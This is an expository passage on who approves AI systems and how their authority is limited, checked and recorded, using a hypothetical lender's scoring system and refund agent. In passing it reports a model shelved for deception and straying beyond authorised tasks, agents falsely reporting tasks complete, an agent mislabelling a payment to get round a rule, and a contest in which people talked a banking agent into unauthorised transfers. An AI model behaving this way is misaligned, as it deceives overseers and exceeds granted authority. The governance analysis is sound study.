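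A deputy minister is a department's most senior civil servant, an assistant deputy minister ranks one step below, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers. The table lists the approvers given in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the changes the government made in June 2025. According to Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a consultancy article, the current directive requires deputy ministers to authorise Level II systems as well. The 2023 version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, required no approval for systems at the two lower levels.

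Under the scoring rules, one mitigation point can determine whether a person must make the final decision in each case. Suppose a department scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%, which means Level III. If it also earns at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the rules deduct 15% from its risk score and the system drops to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. With 61 mitigation points, the department gets no deduction. This gives departments a good reason to add safeguards, but also an incentive to judge their own answers generously when they are one point short.

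Under the instructions, departments that do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for the mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but on the risk questions it makes a poorly understood system look safer. A lender that copied the method should reverse the rule for the risk questions, so that not knowing how the vendor counts income raises the score.

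Departments also score themselves, and Button lists this and the lack of independent enforcement among the directive's weaknesses. Outside review is a partial check. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, departments must publish an expert review, or a plain summary of it, before a system at Level II or above goes into use. The 2024 draft let departments choose the expert from a list that included contractors, and required them to consult the expert but not to follow the advice. A critical review therefore wouldn't stop a launch, though an approver who ignored a published warning would struggle to explain why.

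### Delegation and waivers in the US government

The US federal government encourages agencies to delegate riskier decisions down the hierarchy, whereas Canada sends them up. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, requires agency policies that let agency heads "delegate responsibilities and accountability for risk acceptance" to officials throughout the agency (full text archived in AGORA, *Memo 25-21*, 2025). Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office (OMB), wrote the memorandum to speed up the use of AI.

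Users of the responsibility matrix usually hold that a manager can delegate work but not accountability. Bovens's definition suggests a less absolute view, in which delegation can make a second person accountable without releasing the first. An official who accepts a risk on the agency head's behalf has to answer to the agency head, who still has to answer to Congress. However, the official is accountable in this way only if the agency head asks for an account of the decision.

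The memorandum's main safeguards apply to high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Each agency must have a Chief AI Officer, who sets up a process for identifying these systems and for independent review before anyone accepts their risks. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, the minimum practices include testing before deployment, monitoring and human oversight, and agencies had 365 days to document compliance, a period that ended in April 2026. If an agency cannot properly reduce a system's risks, it must stop using that system.

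The Chief AI Officer can also waive one or more minimum practices for a particular system, but must find in writing that a practice would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a note by the law firm Wiley, adds that agencies must track waivers, report them to OMB and release them publicly. A published waiver is better for accountability than quiet non-compliance because it gives Congress or journalists a reason to ask questions and an official to ask.

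The weak point is the choice of official, because Chief AI Officers must promote AI within their agencies as well as manage its risks. The trade publication MeriTalk quoted a White House fact sheet that describes them as "change agents and AI advocates". An advocate is a poor choice to decide which safeguards to skip, by the banking regulators' test of incentives. The lender would have the same problem if its head of credit could waive the test on part-time workers to meet a launch date. Its matrix could assign waiver decisions to the chief risk officer instead.

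### Named managers in British finance

If the lender operated in Britain, its managers would have personal duties under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to hold individual executives to account for failures in their banks. It began with banks in 2016 and has covered most other financial firms, including consumer lenders, since December 2019.

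A firm must get a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management role, and must submit a statement of that person's responsibilities. If the firm then breaks a rule in that person's area, the regulator can act against the individual as well as the firm, but it must show that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped this plan before the regime started.

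The bank TSB was once in a situation much like the lender's, although it did not involve AI. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had not done enough to make sure the sister company was ready. A lender's chief executive who accepts the vendor's accuracy figure without asking how the vendor measured it would be taking a similar risk.

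The regime has no senior management role for AI. The regulators asked in 2022 whether to create one, and most respondents thought existing arrangements were enough. But only banks, insurers and the largest other firms must assign every part of their business to a senior manager, so in a small lender the scoring system might not appear in any manager's statement. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises lenders' conduct, to explain by the end of the year what it expects of senior managers whose firms use AI.

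### What the EU code asks of model developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models make approval decisions that affect far more people than a lender's do. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models (models that can do many tasks) can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. One part of the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only models that pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that arise from the most advanced capabilities. The chapter's chairs expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies.

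Companies that sign must write a safety framework that describes how they allocate responsibility for these risks, and must confirm it at least two weeks before they put a model on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists four roles they must assign: oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. At the lender, the board would oversee the risks, the head of credit would own them, the chief risk officer would monitor how the head of credit manages them, and an auditor would tell the board whether the arrangement works. The code also requires adequate resources for these roles.

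A company can satisfy the code by giving the monitoring role to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. This separates the roles more clearly than the US memorandum does. But the code does not require a single named approver. Companies commit to releasing a model only when its risk meets criteria they set themselves, so the approver's main job is to apply the company's own standard.

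### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies rarely make public a decision not to approve an AI system, because they tend to announce only the products they release. In an exception in September 2026, OpenAI, one of the code's signatories, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

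Jain explained the refusal, but that does not show who had the authority to decide it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on release, and the board can reverse it. If OpenAI followed that procedure here, the decision belonged to Sam Altman or his delegate. However, the framework was written around dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, so a failure in alignment tests may have gone through a different process.

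The case is good evidence that an internal review can stop a major product after the company has planned its release. It is weaker evidence of how well the review works in general. To judge that, outsiders would also need to know about the models that passed. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to *AI #195* (November 2026) by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Such delays are a real drawback, but an approver who never causes any is probably not refusing anything.

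The lender could give its reason the way OpenAI did. If the chief executive says she refused the scoring system because it mishandles second wages, the vendor knows what to fix and the next lender may hear about the problem. She should also sign the refusal. Otherwise, the head of credit may ask again in three months and find someone more willing to approve the system.

### Whether naming one person helps

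The argument for naming one approver is that this person must answer for the decision if something goes wrong. If a regulator asks why the lender accepted a system that ignored second wages, a named approver can't reply that a committee took the decision. A chief executive who expects to explain the system to a regulator is also more likely to ask, before approving it, how many people in the test sample had two jobs.

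Some evidence supports this earlier effect. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the British regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. This figure deserves caution because the firms were giving their own impressions to their regulator. Psychological experiments suggest a more limited benefit. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research and found that people think more carefully if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who learn this after committing themselves tend to defend what they have already decided. Naming the approver only at sign-off may therefore be too late to make their assessment more careful.

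The main objection is that the named person may be responsible in name only. The problem is worse when that person is senior, because senior people often know least about a system. A Canadian deputy minister may approve a Level III system on the basis of answers that junior staff chose, sometimes without knowing which were correct. A lender's chief executive who has forty systems to approve and an hour a month to do it can't examine any of them properly. She may also have no practical way to refuse if the lender has already paid for the system and dismissed the staff it was meant to replace.

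Personal liability can also change behaviour in unhelpful ways. A manager who fears a fine may collect vendor certificates and legal opinions to protect herself, without learning anything more about the missing wage. After a failure, an organisation may dismiss the person who signed, or blame the loan officers below her, and leave the arrangement that misled her in place. For this reason, Thompson's answer to the problem of many hands included overseers of the organisation's structure. The TSB case suggests that individual and organisational penalties can work together. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, roughly 600 times what Abarca paid.

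Most of these objections are to naming someone without giving them the means to do the job. A committee would need the same information and time, and its members could still point at each other. So the lender should name one approver, but it should expect the name to achieve little unless several other conditions hold:

- **Early appointment.** The chief executive knows that she will decide, and has accepted the role, before the lender signs the contract.
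- **Direct information.** She sees the test results, including refusals broken down by number of employers, and the chief risk officer's objections in his own words.
- **A real power to refuse.** She can delay the launch, demand another test or reject the system, and the contract lets the lender leave without a ruinous penalty.
- **Enough time.** Low-risk tools go to more junior approvers, as in Canada, so that she has few enough systems to study each one.
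- **Someone who asks.** The board questions her about the approval on a fixed date, even if no customer has complained.
- **A handover.** When she leaves, her successor reviews the approval and either takes it over or withdraws it.

The approval also has to specify which version of the system it covers, what the system may be used for, and the limits on what it may do. A chief executive who signs for "the scoring system" may find that she has approved every later version of it, for any loan the credit department chooses.

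## Setting the limits of an AI system's authority before it acts

A vague approval does less damage with the scoring system than with the refund agent, because a loan officer checks each credit recommendation before the applicant hears the result, whereas the agent reads a complaint and sends the money. The lender therefore has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, within which limits and for how long. That decision is a grant of authority, which may take the form of a policy, a contract term or a software setting.

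### What a grant has to settle

A workable grant covers seven matters. For the refund agent, the lender might settle them like this:

| Matter | Question | The refund agent's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the system for? | Correcting fees that the lender charged by mistake |
| Permitted actions | What may it do? | Read complaints and fee histories, refund fees, write to the customer |
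| Limits | How much, and for whom? | $500 per refund, existing customers only |
| Required approvals | Which actions need a person's consent? | Any refund to bank details that changed in the past week |
| Escalation | When must it stop and pass the case on? | The complaint mentions a death, fraud or legal action |
| Expiry | When does the permission lapse by itself? | After six months, or when the supplier changes the model |
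| Withdrawal | Who can end it early? | The operations manager on duty, at once |

Stating the purpose of an agent's authority rules out uses that a list of permitted actions would allow. For example, an agent that may refund fees could calm an angry customer by refunding a fee that the lender charged correctly. The refund would be permitted and below the limit, but it would not serve the purpose of correcting mistakes.

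Approvals and escalation both bring in a person, but escalation relies more on the agent. The payment system can hold every refund to recently changed bank details for approval, whether or not the agent notices anything odd. But the agent can escalate a complaint about a death only if it recognises that the customer is describing one, and the customer may not use the word "death".

If a lender gives an AI agent authority to issue refunds only until a set date, the refunds stop then unless someone reviews the agent and renews its authority. This protects the lender if it forgets to check on the agent. The lender can also withdraw the authority earlier if something goes wrong, but someone has to notice the problem first.

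Limits on an AI system's authority in medicine can be specific. Utah lets an AI system from the company Doctronic help renew prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the system handles only 30-, 60- and 90-day renewals of existing prescriptions for particular chronic conditions. It must pass a case to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex or involves conflicting information. Ordinary software can check the number of days, but clinical complexity is much harder to check because a system that misreads a case may also miss that it is complex.

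### From advice to action within limits

Grants of authority also differ in when a person has to consent. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale for medical systems, and its first four levels fit the lender's systems well.

| Level | What the system may do | What a person does | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present facts | Decides and acts | The system lists a customer's fees |
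| Advice | Recommend | Decides and acts | The system recommends refusing a loan |
| Approval of each action | Prepare an action, ready to carry out | Authorises each action before it takes effect | The agent drafts a refund that waits for an officer's click |
| Action within limits | Act without consent in each case | Sets the limits beforehand and checks afterwards | The agent refunds up to $500 |

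The lender does not plan to use the highest level, adaptive autonomous management. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional, so a system may stay at the advice or approval level permanently.

They assign a level to each combination of task and action, as staff use the system, rather than to the whole product. The refund agent could act freely on small late fees, wait for approval on large ones and only give advice about goodwill payments. The scoring system gives advice if an officer writes the decision herself. If her click on "accept" sends a finished refusal letter, the system is at a higher level, even though the model is the same. Liu and Liu acknowledge that the proposed scale still needs an independent test of whether different people would classify the same system the same way.

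An arrangement can also be at one level on paper and another in practice. In November 2026 Utah's AI office published a draft law on medical AI that tries to prevent this. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft treats a review as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the output for the individual patient before it reaches them, and can change or reject it. The draft does not count checks of a sample, checks after the event, or arrangements in which the output goes ahead unless a clinician stops it. It also does not count a review by a clinician who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge the case.

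By that standard, a loan officer who reviews thirty files an hour is probably not approving each action. The lender has in effect let the scoring system act on its own without setting limits, because everyone assumed that her review would limit it.

### Utah's acne-prescription pilot

A grant of authority can start strict and loosen as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Utah let an AI system from Nolla Health, a New York company, issue first-time prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that physicians would review its work in three stages.

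The permission is narrow. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system serves adults, offers only topical treatments, does not cover severe acne and must choose from preapproved treatment pathways. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the permission lasts twelve months and covers only the service in the company's proposal. Every party must sign any change to the proposal. The state expressly does not endorse the technology, and the company remains fully responsible for monitoring it.

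ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's own description of the stages:

- **The first 100 patients.** Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. This lasts at least four weeks.
- **Up to 500 patients.** The system issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
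- **Later patients.** A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

ASCO AI in Oncology gives a slightly different account, in which one physician approves the early prescriptions, later ones are reviewed daily, and after that a sample is reviewed weekly. According to the company, moving the pilot to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

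Tying each step to results and a fresh approval is better than loosening the limits on a fixed date, but the targets are not very demanding. The company already reports that clinicians agree with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could plausibly be between about 89% and 98%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of patients. Agreement with physicians also doesn't show whether patients' skin improves.

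After the first 100 patients, physicians can no longer stop a bad prescription before it goes out. A patient may have used the cream for several days before anyone reads the file. Utah's draft law would not count reviews done this late as meaningful, and would allow systems that rely on them only under a special agreement like Nolla Health's.

Limits on an AI system's authority do not loosen automatically either. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Doctronic's pilot was still in its initial phase in November, with a practitioner authorising every request. In April the state's medical licensing board had recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a clinician to reassess the patient.

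Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Her point does not settle whether Nolla Health's system is a medical device that needs federal review. Similarly, the lender cannot authorise its agent to do anything the lender itself may not do.

### Why reviewing each act defeats the use of an agent

Two physicians can approve 100 prescriptions in a few weeks. But if the lender's refund agent handles 400 complaints a day and a proper check takes three minutes, checking every case would take 20 hours of work a day, and the lender might as well have its staff answer the complaints themselves.

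In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that better staffing cannot solve this problem. Their example is a secretary agent that handles a research leader's email, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every reply, she loses the time the agent was supposed to save. If she looks only at overall patterns, she may notice a problem only after it has caused harm, or miss it altogether. Each time the agent declines a meeting, the refusal is defensible, because the slot has gone or the topic is minor. Over a week, however, the refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice. She cares about supervising students and would never have accepted this, but she cannot see the pattern from any single refusal.

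They therefore propose anticipatory oversight, in which a person controls the agent mainly by setting the terms on which it acts and revising them after seeing what it did. People still intervene while the agent is working, but under conditions set out in those terms. Gaube and colleagues similarly suggest putting guardrails in place before deployment.

The lender could also check only some refunds, such as one in twenty or just the largest. This is sensible and fits the proposal, but somebody still has to decide, before the agent starts, which refunds to check and what would count as a mistake.

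Setting limits in advance draws on older theories of delegation. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervision of automated machinery into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Baum and colleagues argue that monitoring gets harder as automation grows, so supervisors must do more planning and teaching beforehand and more learning afterwards. The management writer Peter Drucker likewise thought that a manager should set goals and constraints, leave a subordinate to work, and assess the results.

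Drucker's subordinate was a person, though. A new employee in the complaints department would probably learn within a week, by being told or by asking, that the lender never argues with a bereaved family over a late fee. An AI agent doesn't get that week to learn, so the lender has to write down much of what it would leave unsaid to an employee.

### The cycle of specification, action and inspection

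Baum and colleagues call the written terms a normative agenda. It contains the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the conditions for escalation, and what they call considerations. These are the values and commitments that should guide the agent where the rules give no clear answer. One of the lender's considerations might be "treat customers with similar complaints alike".

The agenda then goes through a repeated cycle:

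1. **Specification.** The person in charge writes the agenda and may try it out in a simulation. The lender could run the agent on last year's complaints without letting it pay anyone.
2. **Action.** The agent works within the agenda and hands over the cases that meet an escalation condition.
3. **Inspection.** The person in charge compares what the agent did with the agenda, looks for what the agenda left out, and revises it.

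Inspection might reveal that the refund agent pays customers who threaten to go to the regulator and refuses customers who ask politely, even though each refund could be reasonable by itself. The managers had not thought to write that threats should make no difference, but they can now add it.

Parts of the cycle happen on different schedules. The lender could review escalated cases daily, a sample of refunds weekly and overall patterns quarterly, and rewrite the agenda when its fees change.

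Baum and colleagues do not expect anyone to list every situation in advance. They think moral reasons work as defaults that a new fact can reverse. A mistaken fee, for example, is a good reason for a refund unless an officer has already refunded it. So they reject systems that reduce the agenda to a closed list of rules, even if the list happens to have been right in every case so far.

They also require that revisions reach the running agent quickly and that a person can realistically inspect the agent's record. Machine-readable explanations that nobody can read would not be enough. They conclude that the organisation should postpone using a high-risk agent if current technology cannot meet these requirements.

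This conclusion could rule out a lot. Baum and colleagues cite a live test by Shapira and colleagues that found eleven kinds of failure in AI agents, including reporting a task as complete when it was not. A lender that checks its agent by reading the agent's own summaries would miss that failure, so it should compare the summaries with the payment company's records.

A harder problem is that the cycle relies on mistakes to improve, and the early ones harm customers. Simulation reduces that harm but cannot eliminate it, since last year's complaints cover only the situations that arose last year. Utah's approach of approving every early case is a useful addition because it catches some mistakes that whoever writes the agenda would otherwise learn from too late.

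### Tracking and tracing

Anticipatory oversight is meant to keep an agent under meaningful human control, which the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined by two conditions. The first, tracking, requires a system's behaviour to change when the relevant reasons of the relevant people change.

The lender can test whether the agent tracks its reasons. Suppose the lender decides to waive late fees for customers who have just lost their jobs. It can give the agent the same hundred complaints twice, once under the old agenda and once under the new one. If the agent treats the newly unemployed customers the same way both times, it is not tracking the lender's reason, even if its refunds look sensible.

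A system may respond to some reasons and miss others. Baum and colleagues adopt a distinction between proximal reasons, which are close to a single act, and distal reasons, which are broader plans, values and commitments. A self-driving car may brake and merge well but fail to respond to its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. The refund agent might likewise handle each fee correctly but treat similar customers differently. The agenda is meant to state distal reasons in a form the agent can follow.

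Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system both understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it. The same person must meet both requirements. An engineer may understand the refund agent but have no say over refunds, while a chief executive may have the authority but know only what she has read in the supplier's brochure. The operations manager could satisfy the condition if the lender gave her training and the power to change the agenda.

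The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp raised a difficulty for tracking. Some reasons, such as avoiding needless hardship, apply to everyone, so an agent's response to them does not show whose control it is under. Baum and colleagues answer that reasons enter an agenda through someone's role. The operations manager has to treat customers fairly because she runs the department that handles their complaints. This answer works for a lender with clear job descriptions, but it has less force where nobody's role covers the agent, as when nobody could identify the operator of the agent that attacked the software maintainer.

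### Four ways for the arrangement to fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and argue that each points to a different place where responsibility lies. The refund agent could go wrong in all four ways:

- **Specification.** The agenda omits something that the lender's position required it to include. For example, the managers forget about joint accounts, and the agent pays the wrong half of a divorced couple.
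- **Translation.** The managers mean $500 per customer per month, but an engineer enters $500 per payment.
- **Compliance.** The rule is correct in the software, but the agent gets round it. It labels a goodwill payment as a bank error because only bank errors qualify for a refund.
- **Inspection.** The records show all of this, and nobody reads them, or the reader checks only the total.

A forum seeking an explanation would first ask the managers about the joint accounts, the engineer about the limit, the agent's supplier about the false label, and the reviewer about the unread records. On Baum and colleagues' view, the managers would also owe an explanation in the last three cases, because whoever sets an agent's terms owes one to those the agent harms, even without being at fault.

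They also recognise that writing agendas and keeping logs can become an empty exercise, and they reply that an empty exercise does not count as anticipatory oversight. That is true by their definition, but it gives a regulator little help in telling whether a lender's oversight is genuine. A regulator could ask the lender for the last three revisions of its agenda and the refunds that prompted them, since a lender that has never revised anything is probably not inspecting.

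### How software enforces a grant

The lender could put the $500 limit in the agent's written instructions, but the limit would then depend on the language model following them every time, even when a customer pushes hard for an exception. Separate software between the agent and the payment system would enforce the limit more dependably.

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes software of this kind, called the Open Agent Passport. When an agent wants to do something outside its own conversation, such as move money, its model produces a structured request known as a tool call. The software intercepts the request and applies an authorisation function:

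authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the requested action with its details, such as the amount. P is the agent's credential, or "passport", which states who the agent is, what it may do and within what limits. Π is the policy for that kind of action. D is the decision, which can be allow, deny or escalate, and L is a signed record of it. The function goes through these steps in order:

1. If the credential is not active, deny.
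2. If the credential does not list this kind of action, deny.
3. If no policy exists for the action, deny.
4. If the checks on the agent's identity were weaker than the policy requires, deny.
5. If the request breaks any rule in the policy, deny.
6. If the credential requires approval, escalate to a person.
7. Otherwise, allow.

No language model takes part in these steps, so the same request, credential and policy always produce the same decision. If the software cannot reach the policy, it refuses the request. This assumes that the program running the agent sends every request through the check, which the function cannot guarantee by itself.

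In speed tests, the online version took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, excluding network travel time. A local version took 174 milliseconds. Neither delay would matter to a customer waiting for a refund.

Uchibeke also reports on a public contest in which participants tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded, compared with none of 879 under a restrictive policy. The model declined to request a transfer in about a quarter of the attempts under the permissive policy, so its refusals gave only limited protection.

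The contrast is limited evidence of how well the software works. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software and ran the contest. Participants chose which level to attack rather than being assigned at random. Most importantly, the paper describes the restrictive policy as "zero capabilities, $0 limit", although elsewhere it mentions transfers to listed recipients within limits. If the agent had no permission to pay anyone, a success rate of zero shows only that the software blocked payments, not how well it would separate good refunds from bad ones under a policy that a lender could actually use. Testing this would also have required honest customers and a count of how many the software wrongly turned away.

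The company's version of the software also lacked escalation, which is part of the specification, so users had to add it themselves. This is a serious gap for the lender, because escalation is how a difficult case gets from the agent to a person. Even as specified, the approval setting applies to the whole credential, so it would send every refund that passes the rules to a person, not just the large or unusual ones.

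### A permitted refund can still be wrong

The sample refund policy in Uchibeke's paper has three rules, which cover the amount, the currency and the stated reason. Suppose the lender adopts it with a $500 limit.

A customer complains about a series of late fees, and the agent requests a refund of $700, which the customer may well be owed in full. The software denies the request because the amount exceeds the limit, and returns a reason that the agent can pass on. The denial comes at step 5, before the function considers escalation, so no officer hears about the case unless the lender arranges that separately.

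Another customer is owed $400. The agent requests $400, and the software allows it.

The agent then confuses two customers with the same surname and requests $400 for the wrong one. The software allows this too, because the amount is below the limit, the currency is right, and "fee charged in error" is an accepted reason. The sample policy does not require the agent to state who will receive the money. A list of approved recipients would not help, because both people are customers of the lender.

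The lender could add a rule that the refund must match a fee on the recipient's account. Uchibeke's rules can compare numbers and check values against lists, but they cannot look anything up, so another program would have to supply the fee history. That program should not be the agent, which has just misread an account. Even this rule would fail to block a refund to a customer who had been correctly charged a similar fee.

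The function also checks each request separately, so an agent with a $500 limit could still refund $700 by splitting it into two payments of $350. Uchibeke's sample credential allows 60 requests a minute, and at that rate the agent could pay out $30,000 in a minute. The sample also lists a daily cap, but the software can't enforce one across many payments without running totals, which Uchibeke left to the next version.

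In each of these cases, the signed record is accurate and proves that the agent had permission and that the software checked it. But if the customer who should have received the $400 complains, the lender cannot use the record to answer her, because it doesn't show whether the refund was right.

Software like this can therefore enforce the boundaries in Baum and colleagues' agenda, but not its purposes or considerations. The software applies a closed list of rules, which Baum and colleagues consider inadequate as a full statement of an agent's terms. The two approaches work well together if the lender uses fixed limits to cap the cost of a mistake and inspection to find the mistakes below the cap.

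### When one agent delegates to another

An agent may hand parts of its job to other agents. Suppose the refund agent uses one agent to read account histories and another to write letters. Neither needs to send money, but if both receive a copy of the refund agent's credential, three systems can do so when the lender approved only one.

A delegated permission should cover only the overlap between what the delegating agent may do and what the new task requires. If their limits or expiry dates differ, the lower limit and the earlier date apply. For example, if a refund agent may pay up to $500 until 30 June and asks a helper to refund card fees of up to $50 this afternoon, the helper's permission should be capped at $50 and expire this evening. If the agent asks for a helper that can pay $800, the helper should still get no more than $500.

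Restrictions also have to apply to any agent that is given part of the work. If the refund agent must stop when a complaint mentions a death, the agent that reads the complaint for it must do the same. Overall limits have to apply to the combined total across agents. With a daily limit of $2,000, four helpers that each receive the full allowance could together pay out $8,000.

The separate authorisation software should enforce these rules, not the delegating agent, because a customer could mislead that agent into giving its helper an overly broad permission. The software should work out the overlap, refuse anything wider, and record the whole chain so that the lender can trace a helper's payment back to the person who first gave permission. Narrow permissions limit the harm from one agent's mistake, though they do not make a team of agents reliable.

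Uchibeke defers a formal model of delegation from the first version to a later one. Until the lender has software that can narrow permissions automatically, it could forbid the refund agent to delegate any payments. The lender would lose some speed, but an officer could still easily see which system can move money.

### Withdrawing permissions that are already in use

Withdrawing an agent's authority looks simple in Uchibeke's design, because the software checks the agent's credential at every request and denies the request if it is no longer active. If the operations manager suspends the refund agent at 10:00, the agent's next request should fail.

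Whether it does fail depends on where else the permission exists, so money may continue to leave after the manager has withdrawn the approval. The software may keep a temporary copy of the credential to save time, and that copy may still be marked active. A helper that received its own credential at 9:50 may hold it for another hour. The payment company may have issued an access key that works without the lender's check, and the company may have forty approved refunds waiting to go out at noon.

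Short-lived permissions reduce this problem. If every helper's credential lasts five minutes, none stays valid for more than five minutes after the suspension. Alternatively, the system can check the whole chain at each request, so that a helper's permission fails as soon as the refund agent's does. This works faster but makes every payment depend on a central service. If that service breaks down, a system that refuses by default will stop all refunds, including those customers urgently need. For refunds, wrongly refusing is usually better than wrongly paying, because the lender can pay late but may never recover money it sent to a stranger.

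Suppose the chief executive cancels her approval of the agent after a supplier's update. The technical staff who manage the agent's credentials may not know that the credentials depended on her approval. Each credential should therefore be recorded with the approval it depends on, so that cancelling the approval cancels every permission granted under it. Payments already in the queue need their own rule, such as holding them until an officer has reviewed them.

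The lender can test all this with a drill in which the manager suspends the agent on a quiet morning and the payment company counts the refunds that still go out.

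## Documenting authority and keeping records of decisions

If three refunds still go out after the manager suspends the agent, the lender will want to know what happened and whether anyone had permitted them. It can find out only from existing records, and it needs more than one kind.

### Three kinds of record

| Record | When it begins | Question it answers | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
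| Reasons for adoption | Before the lender chooses a system | Why use this system for this job? | Whether anyone with authority agreed, or what the system later did |
| Authority record | Before use | Who permitted the system to do what, within which limits and until when? | Whether the system kept to those limits |
| Log | During use, automatically | What did the system receive, produce and do? | Whether anyone had permitted it |

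Only an authority record shows that an agent was allowed to pay a refund, because a log shows just that the agent paid it. The signed entries that authorisation software makes can't replace this record, because an engineer may have entered rules that differ from what the managers approved.

The reasons for adopting the agent matter most when a forum asks the lender to justify itself. If the lender bought the agent because customers were waiting nine days for an answer, a regulator can ask whether the wait got shorter and whether two more employees would have shortened it as much. If nobody wrote the reason down, the lender can later choose whichever justification fits the results.

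### What the AI Act will require

The AI Act's record-keeping rules, like its other high-risk duties, will apply to the scoring system from 2 December 2027 but probably not to the refund agent. The 2026 law, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, amends Articles 11 and 27 but does not change the wording of Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26.

| Article | Who | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
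| 11 | Vendor | Write technical documentation before sale | Keep it up to date |
| 12 | Vendor | Build a system that can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Vendor | Keep the documentation available to authorities | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| 19 | Vendor | Keep the logs it controls | At least six months |
| 26 | Lender | Keep the logs it controls | At least six months |
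| 27 | Lender | Assess the effects on fundamental rights | Before first use, with updates |

The technical documentation covers the system's purpose, design, data, risks, performance and oversight. Smaller vendors may use a simplified form that the Commission has to produce. The vendor writes this documentation for authorities and assessment bodies, so the lender may never see it unless the contract requires the vendor to share it.

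According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the EU AI Act requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help both the vendor and the deployer monitor the system. aai-institute's *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record. Among other measures, the guide suggests giving every dataset a unique identifier so that engineers can trace a fault to the data that caused it.

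Only logs for certain biometric systems have required minimum contents, which include the identity of the people who verified a result. A credit-scoring log therefore does not have to name the loan officer who accepted the system's refusal. Technical standards may eventually specify such details, but the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

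Because the retention periods differ, an applicant who complains eight months after a refusal might find that the vendor still has its documentation but both firms have deleted the log of her case. Six months is only the minimum. Article 26 requires deployers to choose a period that suits the system's purpose, and financial institutions keep their logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. The lender should keep its logs for at least as long as applicants can bring a claim. It is required to keep logs only if it controls them, so if the vendor hosts the system, the lender may have no log at all unless it negotiates for a copy.

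The impact assessment is the closest the Act comes to making the lender write down its thinking. Under the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 27*, the duty falls on public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment has six parts:

- how the deployer will use the system
- for how long and how often
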